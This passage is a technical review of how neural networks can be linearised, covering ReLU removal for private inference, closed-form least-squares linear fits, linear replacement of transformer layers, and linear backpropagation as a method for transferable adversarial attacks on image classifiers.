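A tail collapses into one matrix only if entire layers lose their activations, which is a stricter requirement than removing activations from single channels across the network. *ResNets Are Deeper Than You Think* (Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand, 2025) compared the two approaches on a RepVGG-A2. This network has 23 layers, no skip connections around its activations, and 76.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. In one version the penalty could linearise single channels, and in the other only complete layers. The two versions were about equally accurate down to an average of 12 activations per path. Below that, the layer-wise version was less accurate, and the gap grew as more activations were removed.

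They argue that the gap arises because channel-wise removal leaves a mixture of short and long nonlinear paths, as in a residual network, while layer-wise removal makes every path equally short. In line with this, the gap was small when they started from a ResNet-56 with skip connections, at least until the average fell to about 4. A residual network may therefore tolerate a linear tail better than a plain one such as VGG-19.

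Removing a whole layer of activations lets the linear layers on either side merge, which makes the network shallower. Two consecutive 3 × 3 convolutions, for example, become one 5 × 5 convolution, apart from effects at the image border. Layer Folding (Dror and colleagues, 2021) cut a ResNet-56 to 10 layers this way. Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff report that it kept an accuracy of 90.29% on CIFAR-10 and 67.04% on CIFAR-100. In *Making Models Shallow Again*, Kundu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) choose which layers to merge by how sensitive each block is to losing its ReLUs. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100, they report up to 1.73 times fewer ReLUs and 1.47 times fewer linear operations without a significant loss of accuracy.

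### Counting individual ReLUs

The most detailed counts come from private inference, in which a server runs its network on a client's data without seeing it. The cryptography makes matrix multiplication fairly fast and each ReLU slow, so researchers try to keep as few ReLUs as they can.

Cho, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Network Linearization for Efficient Private Inference*, choose them one by one. In the notation of *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025), a review of the field, this kind of method replaces each ReLU with the mixture

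α·ReLU(x) + (1 − α)·x

and learns α during training. For positive x the mixture equals x, and for negative x it equals (1 − α)x, so it is the same function as a PReLU with slope 1 − α. A penalty drives most of the α towards zero. At the end, a threshold turns each unit into a full ReLU or the identity, and further training repairs the damage.

Rakhlin, Jevnisek and Avidan (2025), in *Coordinate Descent for Network Linearization*, point out that thresholding α lowers accuracy, because units with a small α were still contributing some nonlinearity. They avoid the threshold by removing ReLUs outright. They start from a partly linear network made by the method of Cho and colleagues, then test up to 50 random groups of 100 ReLUs, delete the group whose removal does the least harm on the training data, fine-tune, and repeat.

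The table shows the test accuracy, in per cent, that Rakhlin and colleagues report for a ResNet-18 after both methods. Published counts of the ReLUs in the full network range from about 490,000 to 570,000, and the shares are based on the lower figure.

| ReLUs kept | Share | CIFAR-10, Cho | CIFAR-10, Rakhlin | CIFAR-100, Cho | CIFAR-100, Rakhlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 31% | 94.26 | 94.94 | 76.13 | 77.27 |
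| 100,000 | 20% | 93.50 | 93.78 | 75.42 | 76.50 |
| 20,000 | 4% | 90.76 | 90.78 | 69.38 | 69.70 |
| 15,000 | 3% | 88.43 | 89.65 | 67.17 | 68.85 |
| 9,000 | 2% | 86.97 | 87.49 | 62.80 | 64.80 |
| 6,000 | 1% | 84.39 | 85.65 | 57.65 | 61.78 |

In *DeepShare*, Bornfeld and Avidan (2025) trained the full network with the help of a second network, and it reached 78.23% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Removing four fifths of the ReLUs therefore lowers accuracy by about two points with the better method. Going from 4% to 1% of the ReLUs lowers it by another eight points.

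These networks are still far from linear, because 6,000 ReLUs can switch on and off in an enormous number of combinations, each giving a different matrix. Accuracy also depends heavily on what replaces the missing ReLUs. With 6,000 ReLUs kept on CIFAR-100, replacing the rest with the identity gives 61.78% at best, while Bornfeld and Avidan report 73.79% for AutoReP, which replaces them with quadratic functions. Their own method reaches 76.13%. It writes a ReLU as its input times a gate that is 1 or 0, computes the gate for a few channels, and reuses those gates for the other channels. Every unit can then remain nonlinear even though only 6,000 gates are computed. The training recipes differ, so the comparison is rough, but a gap of more than ten points suggests that the network still needs nonlinearity where the ReLUs were, and that far fewer gates need to be computed separately.

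### Which activations to remove

Where the ReLUs are in a network matters as much as how many there are. *DeepReDuce* (2021) removes ReLUs a whole layer at a time, which makes it the closest method to that of Guo and colleagues. It is based on the observation that ReLUs are unevenly distributed across layers and contribute unequally to accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes, it reaches 57.51% accuracy with about 197,000 ReLUs, according to Bornfeld and Avidan. Cho and colleagues' method, which selects ReLUs unit by unit, reaches 63.39% with about 198,000.

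Cho and colleagues also found that their method removes mostly early ReLUs and keeps the late ones. Guo and colleagues removed late ReLUs, probably including some of the most useful activations in the network. That would explain why losing only 14% of the ReLUs damaged VGG-19 so much, when a ResNet-18 can lose 80% with little loss of accuracy after retraining. However, a tail that is linear in the features requires removing the ReLUs between the features and the output. Removing early ReLUs instead would keep more accuracy but leave the final layers nonlinear.

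More recent methods score the importance of each ReLU before removing any. *ReLUPruner* (Li, Liu and colleagues) estimates importance with a Taylor expansion. *PrivShap* (Xu et al., 2025) uses Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among the contributors, and reports similar accuracy with about 2.5 times fewer ReLUs than earlier methods. All of these methods aim for accuracy, and accuracy figures don't show whether the resulting networks also make better surrogates for attacks.

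### Language models

*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) studies how much nonlinearity the small language models GPT-2 and Pythia need. Each layer of these models has an attention step and an MLP, which is two matrices with an activation between them. Balogh replaced the whole MLP with a linear map fitted to its inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens of text, rather than deleting the activation. Balogh then measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better.

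Replacing any single MLP in GPT-2 Large raised perplexity by at most 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing the first MLP raised it by 513%, while replacing some of the middle ones raised it by less than 4%. Even where replacing one MLP had little effect, replacing many had a large one. Balogh replaced the MLPs of GPT-2 Medium one after another, starting from the middle, and fine-tuned the rest of the model after each replacement. Replacing five of the 24 MLPs did not raise perplexity, but replacing eight raised it by 20.6% and replacing twelve raised it by 71.9%.

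After the first four replacements, perplexity was below its original level, and Balogh concludes that the nonlinear MLPs in those layers were harmful. But a control run suggests that the improvement came from fine-tuning. In a longer experiment, perplexity on Wikipedia text fell by 13.5% with four linear MLPs and by 14.8% after the same amount of fine-tuning with every MLP intact. Only a version that could still switch back to the nonlinear MLPs did better than the control, with a fall of 17.3%.

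## Fitting the closest linear model to a network

Balogh used regression to find the linear maps that replaced GPT-2's MLPs. Regression can also be applied to a whole network to get the closest linear fit. For a network with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs, Belrose and Rigg compute that fit from the weights, without running the network on any data.

### The least-squares solution

Write the fit as βᵀx + α, where β is a matrix with one column per output and α is a vector of constants. The task is to minimise

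E‖f(x) − βᵀx − α‖²,

where E is the average over the inputs. This is ordinary linear regression with the network's outputs as the data, and its solution is

β = Cov[x]⁻¹ Cov[x, f(x)], α = E[f(x)] − βᵀE[x].

Cov[x, f(x)] measures how strongly each pixel varies with each output. Neighbouring pixels tend to brighten together, so a pixel that has no effect on an output can still vary with it. Multiplying by the inverse of Cov[x], the covariance matrix of the pixels, corrects for this.

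The formula holds for any f. The hard part is evaluating E[f(x)] and Cov[x, f(x)], which for MNIST are integrals over 784 dimensions. Belrose and Rigg reduce them to one-dimensional integrals by assuming Gaussian inputs and a single hidden layer,

f(x) = W₂ψ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where ψ is the activation. The number entering a hidden unit, y = w·x + b, is a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian too. Its mean is μ = w·E[x] + b and its variance is σ² = wᵀCov[x]w. The unit's average output is therefore an integral over y alone.

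The covariance takes one more step. Because pixel xⱼ and y are jointly Gaussian, xⱼ splits into a multiple of y, with factor Cov[xⱼ, y]/σ², and a remainder that is independent of y. The remainder adds nothing to the covariance with ψ(y), which leaves only Cov[y, ψ(y)] to find. Integration by parts gives σ²E[ψ′(y)] for it, because the derivative of the normal density is the density times −(y − μ)/σ². Together these give Stein's lemma:

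Cov[xⱼ, ψ(y)] = Cov[xⱼ, y] · E[ψ′(y)].

Belrose and Rigg write the left-hand side as E[ψ(y)xⱼ], which is equivalent only when xⱼ has mean zero, so an implementation for ordinary pixel values should subtract the means.

Applying the lemma to every unit gives Cov[x, f(x)] = Cov[x]W₁ᵀDW₂ᵀ, where the diagonal matrix D holds each unit's average slope E[ψ′(y)]. The inverse covariance in the solution then cancels, and

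βᵀ = W₂DW₁.

The Jacobian at a single input is the same product with that input's slopes in place of D, so βᵀ is the average Jacobian. For Gaussian inputs, βᵀ is also the average Jacobian of deeper networks.

Slopes of opposite sign can cancel in the average. The network from the first section that returns |x| has slope −1 for negative x and 1 for positive x, so its closest linear fit over centred Gaussian inputs is flat. A coefficient near zero may therefore mean that the network ignores a pixel, or that it uses the pixel in opposite ways on different inputs.

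### A line for each ReLU

For a ReLU, the average slope is the share of inputs on which the unit is active, Φ(μ/σ). The unit's mean output is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where φ is the standard normal density. Subtracting the slope times μ leaves the intercept. The closest linear fit therefore replaces every ReLU with a line of its own,

ReLU(y) ≈ Φ(μ/σ)·y + σφ(μ/σ),

and the layers then merge into one.

Learning theorists get the same coefficients from the Hermite expansion, which writes a function as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated under the normal distribution. In *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations* (2021), the constant and first-order terms of a one-hidden-layer network match the closest linear fit for standard normal inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) lists the terms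 of every order for a ReLU with any μ and σ. The terms beyond the first order make up the linear fit's error, so one can compute the size of the error from them. *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) uses the same expansion to define a "coefficient of non-linearity" for activation functions.

### What removal does to a single unit

If the input y to a ReLU is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the output has mean 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and variance 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.34. The best linear fit to the output is 0.5y + 0.40. Its variance is 0.25, which is 73% of the output's variance.

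Activation removal uses a slope of 1 instead. The error is then ReLU(y) − y = ReLU(−y), the mirror image of the unit's output. It has the same variance as the output, so the line explains none of that variance even with the best intercept. With no intercept, the FVU is 147%.

The result depends on how often the unit is active. The table gives the FVU of both lines for other values of μ/σ, with the best intercept in each case.

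| μ/σ | Share of inputs on which the unit is active | FVU, best line | FVU, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 91% | about 17,000% |
| −1 | 16% | 63% | 1,098% |
| 0 | 50% | 27% | 100% |
| 1 | 84% | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 98% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Removing the nonlinearity is harmless for units that are nearly always on, but for units that are nearly always off, it lets through a large signal where the network has almost none. This error outweighs everything else about the unit.

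The 100% in the middle row also holds for a whole network with one hidden layer, no biases and Gaussian inputs centred on zero, however many units it has. Removal gives exactly twice the coefficients of the closest fit, and its error has the same variance as the network's output. The coefficients have the same signs as those of the closest fit, so removal can ruin the output without changing the direction of an attack. In this special case, halving the output weights and correcting the constant would turn the removal surrogate into the closest fit.

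Fine-tuning may have partly repaired the VGG-19 of Guo and colleagues in this way, since rescaling is easy to learn. But rescaling can't have been the whole repair, because units in a trained network are not equally active, so removal also changes the direction, as it did in the two-unit example.

### Other activations and other input distributions

GELU, the activation in GPT-2, is a smooth relative of the ReLU that multiplies its input by Φ(u). With t = μ/√(1 + σ²), the average slope that Belrose and Rigg derive for it simplifies to

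Φ(t) + μφ(t)/(1 + σ²)^(3/2).

For a GELU unit whose input is centred on zero, the best line again has slope one half. GELU has the same mirror symmetry as ReLU, since GELU(u) − u = GELU(−u), so subtracting u from a centred unit's output explains none of the variance either. When the input has standard deviation 1, the best line explains 72% of the variance, almost the same as for a ReLU.

Many recent language models use gated units, which apply an activation ψ to one weighted sum, y, and multiply the result by a second weighted sum, z. Belrose and Rigg prove a theorem that turns averages of such products into one-dimensional integrals, so gated layers also have a closed-form fit. The fit may be poor, however, even when the layer is a simple function. If a gate has no activation and both y and z average zero, the product yz has an average gradient of zero, so the closest linear fit is a constant.

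Real data is rarely Gaussian, but Belrose and Rigg defend the assumption by arguing that a Gaussian adds the least information beyond the mean and covariance, so the fit depends less on peculiarities of the training set. They also extend the method to Gaussian mixtures, using one component per digit for MNIST. People find samples from this mixture hard to tell from real digits. The overall covariance is the average covariance within the components plus the covariance of their means, and the same rule applies to the covariance between inputs and outputs. The coefficients therefore reflect both the average Jacobian and how the outputs change from one digit's mean image to another's.

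### How to check the fit

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the natural measure of fit because least squares minimises it. For a network with several outputs, FVU is the total squared error divided by the total variance, so outputs with higher variance count for more.

For a classifier, FVU can be too strict or too lenient. If a surrogate adds 10 to every logit, its squared error is huge, but the softmax returns the same probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities directly. It is the average over inputs of Σ p log(p/q), where p holds the network's class probabilities and q the surrogate's, and is zero only if the two sets of probabilities match. A third measure, agreement, is the share of inputs on which both models rank the same class first. Doubling every logit leaves agreement at 100%, but it makes the surrogate overconfident and raises the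 KL divergence. Agreement also differs from accuracy, because a faithful surrogate should repeat the network's mistakes.

All three depend on the inputs used for the test. A fit can score well on the distribution it was fitted to but badly on real images, or well on real images but badly on perturbed ones. Low error on ordinary images doesn't guarantee good coefficients in directions where those images hardly vary, because a wrong coefficient there has almost no effect on the output. This matters for an attack because a signed perturbation moves every pixel by the full budget, including pixels that are black in nearly every digit.

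### Linear and quadratic fits during training

Belrose and Rigg used their formulas to track how an MNIST classifier with one hidden layer of ReLUs changed during training. They saved the network at intervals and fitted a linear function to each saved version, with the Gaussian mixture as the input distribution.

The FVU of the linear fit fell over the first few hundred training steps, so the network at first became more linear. The FVU then rose sharply between about 500 and 1,000 steps and kept rising until about step 4,000. The KL divergence also rose over that period but did not fall first. Belrose and Rigg suggest that training first removes noise left over from the random initial weights. But the initial fall is weak evidence about the network's complexity, because it appears in only one of the two measures.

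Belrose and Rigg also fitted quadratic functions, which add the squares of the pixels and the products of all pixel pairs to the linear terms. The quadratic FVU stayed nearly constant while the linear FVU rose, and at the end of training the quadratic fit still explained over 95% of the variance. Most of what the network learned beyond a linear function was therefore quadratic. They connect this to earlier evidence that networks learn simple statistics of their data first and more complex ones later. A linear surrogate thus describes an early version of this network better than the finished one.

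These scores are for synthetic digits drawn from the mixture. In a separate experiment, removing the fit's main singular directions from real test images also destroyed the network's accuracy, so the coefficients capture features the network relies on.

Quadratic fits take a lot of memory and computation. MNIST's 784 pixels give 784 × 785/2 = 307,720 squares and pairwise products. Their covariance matrix has about 95 billion entries, too many for the memory of an H100 graphics card, and the time to solve the regression grows with the sixth power of the number of pixels. Belrose and Rigg avoided the full calculation by starting from the solution for independent standard normal pixels, where the covariance matrix is diagonal, and then improving it by gradient descent on samples from the mixture. They consider fits above degree two infeasible for large layers.

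### Deeper networks

The closed form no longer applies with a second hidden layer, because the values entering that layer have passed through ReLUs and are not Gaussian. The simplest remedy is regression on samples, which means drawing inputs, running the network on them, estimating the two covariances and solving for β. This works at any depth and for any input distribution.

An MNIST fit has 785 coefficients per output, so a regression on fewer images than that can match the network perfectly on those images and still fail on new ones. The samples also can't determine the coefficients of pixels that are always black. Ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on large coefficients, gives a unique answer but sets those coefficients to zero. The closed form for a single Gaussian avoids this problem because W₂DW₁ is computed from the network's weights and has an entry for every pixel.

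Solving the regression by gradient descent is risky, because stopping too early can make a nearly linear layer look strongly nonlinear. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) fitted a linear map to one layer of GPT-2 both by gradient descent and by solving the regression exactly. The exact solution explained 95% of the variance, but the map from gradient descent explained only about 25% after 3,000 steps. Inputs to that layer vary far more in some directions than in others, and gradient descent learns slowly along the directions with little variation, so it needed about 50,000 steps to converge.

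Another approach replaces each ReLU with its best line, one layer at a time. If the calculation treats the inputs to later layers as Gaussian, it computes their slopes from the wrong distribution. For example, suppose that a second ReLU, with weight 1 and no bias, follows the centred unit described above. Its input is never negative, so it changes nothing, and the closest fit to the pair still has slope 0.5. But a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation as that input (0.40 and 0.58) would be positive only 75% of the time. The layer-by-layer calculation would therefore give the second ReLU a slope of 0.75, and the pair a slope of 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.38.

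*NN2Poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021) also goes layer by layer but uses Taylor expansions instead of averages. The method expands each activation around zero, inserts the polynomial from the previous layer, and collects the terms into one polynomial in the original inputs. The degree multiplies at every layer, so four hidden layers with third-order expansions give degree 3⁴ = 81. The method therefore discards all terms above a chosen degree. The activation must be smooth at zero, which rules out the ReLU.

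Choosing degree one gives a linear surrogate. Its slopes match the Jacobian at x = 0, apart from the error of truncating the Taylor series, so it is a local linearisation at one point applied to every input. For tanh units without biases, it is the same as activation removal, because tanh has slope 1 at zero.

Such a fit works only if the units stay near zero. Morala and colleagues ensure this during training by scaling the inputs to between −1 and 1 and requiring the absolute values of each hidden unit's incoming weights to sum to 1. In their test on simulated data, the polynomial matched a network trained with this constraint but not one trained without it. The constraint also slowed learning.

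On Covertype, which uses 54 measurements to predict one of seven forest types, Morala and colleagues trained a constrained network with three hidden layers of 100 tanh units. The linear polynomial, with 55 terms per class, agreed with the network on 99.3% of predictions. The quadratic one, with 1,540 terms, did no better, and the cubic one, with 29,260 terms, agreed on only 95.3%, because higher-order Taylor polynomials become inaccurate faster outside the range where they are accurate. The high agreement is probably due as much to the constraint as to the method, since tanh is almost straight near zero and the network was therefore already close to linear. The network's accuracy was 71.7%, and it never predicted one of the seven types. Morala and colleagues leave images to future work because the number of terms grows so fast with the number of inputs.

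### Linear maps in place of a transformer's feedforward layers

Each feedforward layer (MLP) in a transformer has one hidden layer, so it is a natural place to apply these fits. The surrogate is linear in the features entering one MLP, while the rest of the model stays nonlinear.

Early results seemed to conflict, largely because of the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) used almost 900,000 word pieces to fit linear maps to the feedforward layers of BERT, and the maps left 30 to 60% of the variance unexplained. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024) reported linearity scores close to 1 for the layers of every decoder it tested. If a layer's own contribution is unrelated to its input and has 5% of the input's variance, copying the input explains 95% of the variance of the sum but nothing of what the layer computes. When the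 2024 study subtracted the input from the output, its scores dropped considerably.

Whipp measured only the feedforward layer's own output, fitted it with the exact least-squares solution and scored the fit on held-out text. The three models each have 12 layers of the same width. The table gives the percentage of variance explained.

| Layer | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 92 | 96 |
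| 2 | 95 | 45 | 47 |
| 3 | 99.6 | 66 | 59 |
| 4 | 65 | 96 | 98 |
| 5 | 58 | 72 | 39 |
| 6 | 40 | 74 | 37 |
| 7 | 30 | 71 | 42 |
| 8 | 25 | 78 | 44 |
| 9 | 22 | 82 | 50 |
| 10 | 27 | 84 | 50 |
| 11 | 67 | 86 | 56 |
| 12 | 71 | 99 | 90 |

GPT-2 and Pythia-160m both use GELU, but their profiles are very different, so the activation function does not determine how linear a layer is. This agrees with the calculation for a single unit, where how linear the unit is depends on which side of the bend its inputs fall, and training determines that. The profiles hardly changed when Whipp replaced the Wikipedia text with *Moby-Dick* or a book of mathematical puzzles.

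A quadratic term helped much less than it did on MNIST. Whipp added a low-rank quadratic term (rank 16) to each linear map, and in the median layer it explained less than one additional percentage point of variance. A full quadratic fit to these layers would need 295,296 squares and products, so the test doesn't rule out a more complicated quadratic part.

High explained variance also turned out to be a poor guide to whether the model still works. Replacing the first layer of llama-160m, where the linear map explains 96% of the variance, raised perplexity by 76 from a starting value of about 41. Replacing GPT-2's first layer, with only 79% explained, raised it by 2.6 from about 64. In the larger TinyLlama-1.1B, linear maps explained just 4 to 7% of the variance in the two layers tested, yet the replacements raised perplexity by only 3 to 5. (For the typical feature in those two layers, the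 map did worse on held-out text than a constant guess. Least squares can't do that on the data it was fitted to, so overfitting may account for part of the low score.)

One reason for the mismatch is that a few features can dominate the variance. In GPT-2's third layer, the 99.6% comes almost entirely from a single direction, and the map explains only 16% of the variance of the median feature. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) shows that variance is a poor measure of importance. When GPT-2's activations were reduced from 768 directions to the 8 with the most variance, they kept about 95% of their variance, but perplexity rose from 47 to 3,441.

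The damage also varies from token to token. In a middle layer of GPT-2 Medium, Balogh found that the linear map raised the loss by 0.003 on the median token but by 0.45 or more on the worst 5% of tokens. The worst-affected tokens differed between texts, so an analyst can't use a fixed list of words to decide where the linear map is safe. Balogh instead trained a simple classifier on the activations to send each token through either the map or the MLP. When used in one layer of GPT-2 at a time, the classifier sent 25 to 56% of tokens through the map and raised perplexity by less than 1%.

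Some interpretability researchers use the linear map as one part of a larger surrogate. A transcoder is a model that reproduces an MLP's output using only a few active features at a time. According to *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), adding a linear path from input to output made transcoders more accurate without making their features harder to interpret.

### Attention layers and whole blocks

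The same regression can replace other parts of a transformer. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher, 2025) replaces some attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, with linear maps that act on each token separately. It chooses which layers to replace using an upper bound on the FVU. This bound is the sum of 1 − ρ² over all the canonical correlations ρ between a layer's inputs and outputs. The bound is useful for ranking layers but is a poor estimate of the actual error. With thousands of dimensions it can run into the hundreds, while the true FVU of a least-squares fit never exceeds 1 on the data used to fit it.

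The table shows Mistral-7B's average accuracy (%) on eight benchmarks when attention layers or whole blocks (attention and MLP together) are replaced. The original model scores 70.2. For comparison, the table includes an earlier method that deletes the layers without replacing them.

| Number replaced | Attention, linear | Attention, deleted | Blocks, linear | Blocks, deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
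| 4 | 70.1 | 70.0 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| 8 | 70.0 | 69.4 | 59.4 | 56.2 |
| 12 | 68.3 | 66.5 | 49.4 | 37.3 |
| 16 | 58.8 | 52.9 | – | – |

Replacing eight of the 32 attention layers with linear maps barely lowers benchmark scores, but deleting eight layers also lowers them by less than a point. Much of the success therefore comes from replacing layers that contribute little on these benchmarks. The linear maps are clearly better than deletion only when more than eight layers are replaced.

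Salfati measured how well linear maps fit whole blocks of the same model, after subtracting the residual. The variance explained rose from 17% in the first block to 58% in the sixteenth and 93% in the last. Replacing the last block with its linear map raised perplexity by only 1.7. For GPT-2, Salfati reports about 95% in every block, far above Whipp's figures for its middle layers. These figures are not directly comparable, because Salfati's blocks include attention and the score counts a constant offset as explained variance.

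As with GPT-2's MLPs, linear fits that work when one block is replaced fail when several are replaced. When Salfati replaced five blocks in sequence, the variance explained by the new fits fell from 94% to 60%, and perplexity rose by 151. Each replacement adds an error that the residual connections carry forward. It also changes the inputs to later blocks, so they no longer receive the distribution on which their linearity was measured.

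*ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues, 2025) replaces several consecutive blocks with one linear map instead of fitting a separate map for each. It fits the map to the blocks' combined effect and merges it into the weights of the block before them. With a quarter of Llama 2 7B removed and no retraining, the least-squares map kept 89.9% of the original average score on ten benchmarks. A map that minimised the angle between the predicted and actual activations, instead of the squared error, kept 92.5%. These averages understate the damage because they include a three-way classification test on which the original model scored 33%, no better than guessing, and so had no accuracy above chance to lose. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, accuracy fell from 71.3% to 59.4% even with the better map.

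## Removing activations from the backward pass only

Deleting activations or fitting a linear map changes a network's outputs, usually for the worse, but a gradient attack only needs the gradient to be more linear. Linear backpropagation (LinBP), the main method Guo and colleagues proposed, therefore keeps every activation when the network classifies an image and ignores some of them only when computing the gradient.

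### The procedure

1. Choose a layer k. The layers before it form the front h, and the layers from k onwards form the tail.
2. Run the image through the whole network with every ReLU working, and record the class probabilities p.
3. Start the backward pass as usual with p − e_y, the probabilities minus the true label.
4. Carry this vector back through the tail by multiplying it by each weight matrix in turn. Where ordinary backpropagation would zero the entries of inactive units, leave them alone.
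5. Continue through the front with ordinary backpropagation, masks included.
6. Give the result to FGSM, I-FGSM or another attack in place of the gradient. An iterative attack repeats steps 2 to 5 each time.

The result is

J_h(x)ᵀAᵀ(p − e_y), with A = W_d … W_k,

where J_h is again the Jacobian of the front. The true gradient has a ReLU mask between each pair of neighbouring matrices in A.

At (−2, 0) in the two-unit network from the section on linear approximation, the ReLUs receive −0.2 and −2.6, so both are off and the true gradient is zero. LinBP treats both as active and returns (0.6, 0.8) − (0.8, −0.6) = (−0.2, 1.4). Activation removal gives the same direction, and with either method a signed step from this point has no effect until ε exceeds 1.

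### Why no fine-tuning is needed

The forward pass is that of the trained network, so VGG-19 keeps its accuracy and there is no damage to repair. This affects the gradient through p. If the late ReLUs are deleted instead, J_h and A are the same, but p comes from the damaged network. (Max-pooling layers in the tail add another difference, because the forward pass decides which positions they send the gradient to.)

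The change in p can matter a lot. Suppose the damaged network assigns nearly all its probability to frog when shown a picture of a cat. Its p − e_y then points from cat to frog, so the attack pushes towards a class that may have nothing to do with the picture. The intact network might give most of its remaining probability to dog, which other networks probably also confuse with cat. In the CIFAR-10 test from the section on removing activations, a single FGSM step with LinBP fooled the wide residual network 55.64% of the time, almost twice as often as after deleting the ReLUs.

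With I-FGSM, LinBP fooled the three victim models in that test 91.60%, 92.06% and 89.86% of the time. These rates are within a percentage point of those for the best fine-tuned surrogate, and LinBP doesn't require choosing a fine-tuning epoch.

### Not the gradient of the network's loss

A gradient should predict how a function changes, at least over short distances, but LinBP's vector doesn't do this for the network it comes from. Between (−2, 0) and (0, 0), the output of the two-unit network rises from 0 to 1, while LinBP's constant slope of −0.2 along x₁ predicts a fall of 0.4.

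When LinBP skips every ReLU for a single output, it returns the gradient of the network without its ReLUs. With a loss, the vector it returns is usually not the gradient of any function. For the squared loss ½(f(x) − c)² on the same network, LinBP returns (f(x) − c)·(−0.2, 1.4). At (0, 0), the first component changes by −0.2 × 0.8 = −0.16 per unit of x₂, and the second by 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 per unit of x₁. In a true gradient these rates would be equal, because both are the same mixed second derivative. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) encounters the same difficulty in its analysis of LinBP and attributes it to the forward and backward passes belonging to two different functions.

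LinBP can return a gradient with the wrong sign, so an attack that follows it can lower the loss it is meant to raise. For example, the network ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x) has slope 1 for positive x, but LinBP returns 1 − 2 = −1 everywhere.

A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that LinBP is a case of backward pass differentiable approximation, a technique that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published in 2018 for attacking defences with useless gradients. The technique deliberately mismatches the two passes, running the real network forward and differentiating a substitute with more useful gradients on the way back. Guo and colleagues use this to explain why LinBP sometimes beats the white-box attack on the surrogate itself. At ε = 0.03, one LinBP step fooled VGG-19 92.50% of the time, against 66.68% for one step along VGG-19's own gradient. A ReLU whose input is slightly below zero has no slope, yet a step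 of size ε may well switch it on. LinBP includes such units in the gradient, but it also includes units that no permitted step could switch on.

### The correction for residual blocks

Residual networks need an adjustment. The derivative of a residual block is 1 + W_i M_i W_{i+1}, where the 1 comes from the skip connection, the other term comes from the weighted branch, and M_i is the ReLU mask. Guo and colleagues write the matrices in the order of the backward pass. Dropping the mask gives 1 + W_i W_{i+1}. Few units are active in late layers, so the unmasked branch can be much larger than the masked one. The skip connection then contributes a smaller share of the gradient. Guo and colleagues wanted to avoid this because Wu and colleagues had found in 2020 that attacks transfer better when more of the gradient comes through the skip connections.

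They therefore use 1 + α_i W_i W_{i+1}, with

α_i = ‖W_i M_i W_{i+1}‖ / ‖W_i W_{i+1}‖.

If the branch has size 0.2 with its mask and 0.8 without it, α is 0.25 and the corrected branch has size 0.2 again. The correction restores the balance between branch and skip connection that the network had on that image, but the branch keeps the direction of the linear version. If every unit in the block is active, α is 1 and LinBP matches ordinary backpropagation.

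A reviewer asked what would happen with α fixed at 1 in every block. The published paper doesn't include that experiment, so its results don't separate the effect of the correction from the effect of dropping the masks.

### The choice of k

If k is the last layer, nothing changes, because no ReLU follows it. If k is 1, every mask disappears and the gradient is one fixed matrix times p − e_y. Guo and colleagues chose values in between, skipping ReLUs in the last two convolutional blocks of VGG-19 and in the last eight of the sixteen residual blocks of ResNet-50.

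They took these positions from a guideline for the intermediate level attack (ILA), a rival method that also depends on the choice of a layer. A real attacker could follow the guideline because it requires only the surrogate. The success of both methods varied considerably with the position, and LinBP matched or beat ILA at the positions that suited it. Another reviewer asked for a theoretical reason to prefer the last blocks, but the evidence for choosing them is still empirical.

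*Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Tong and He, 2023) later tested changes to different numbers of layers in ResNet-50, using a different replacement slope. Changing the backward pass of only the last ReLU layer already gave a large gain. Including earlier layers helped further at first, then made little difference for most victims and slightly worsened results for a few, such as PNASNet.

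### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Guo and colleagues compared LinBP with three methods that were recent in 2020. ILA starts from a finished adversarial example and pushes the features of one layer as far as possible in the direction that example had already moved them. TAP (transferable adversarial perturbations) disturbs the features of several layers at once. SGM, the skip gradient method of Wu and colleagues, shrinks the gradient of every residual branch by a constant factor, so it works only on networks with skip connections.

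The table gives average success rates, in per cent, on five other networks in each case. I-FGSM ran for 100 steps on CIFAR-10 and 300 on ImageNet.

| Surrogate and dataset | ε | I-FGSM | SGM | TAP | ILA | LinBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 71.24 | – | 88.24 | 90.28 | 92.82 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 51.53 | – | 73.93 | 73.54 | 78.38 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.1 | 63.08 | 81.40 | 94.09 | 93.16 | 96.89 |
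| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.05 | 38.64 | 52.12 | 64.12 | 67.76 | 75.53 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.03 | 22.18 | 32.03 | 33.78 | 40.98 | 46.24 |

LinBP outperformed the other attacks at every budget and also combined well with them. At ε = 0.05 on ImageNet, LinBP with ILA reached 83.62%, and adding SGM raised this to 84.72%. These comparisons are historical, since a 2026 review by Wang and colleagues covers more than a hundred transfer attacks.

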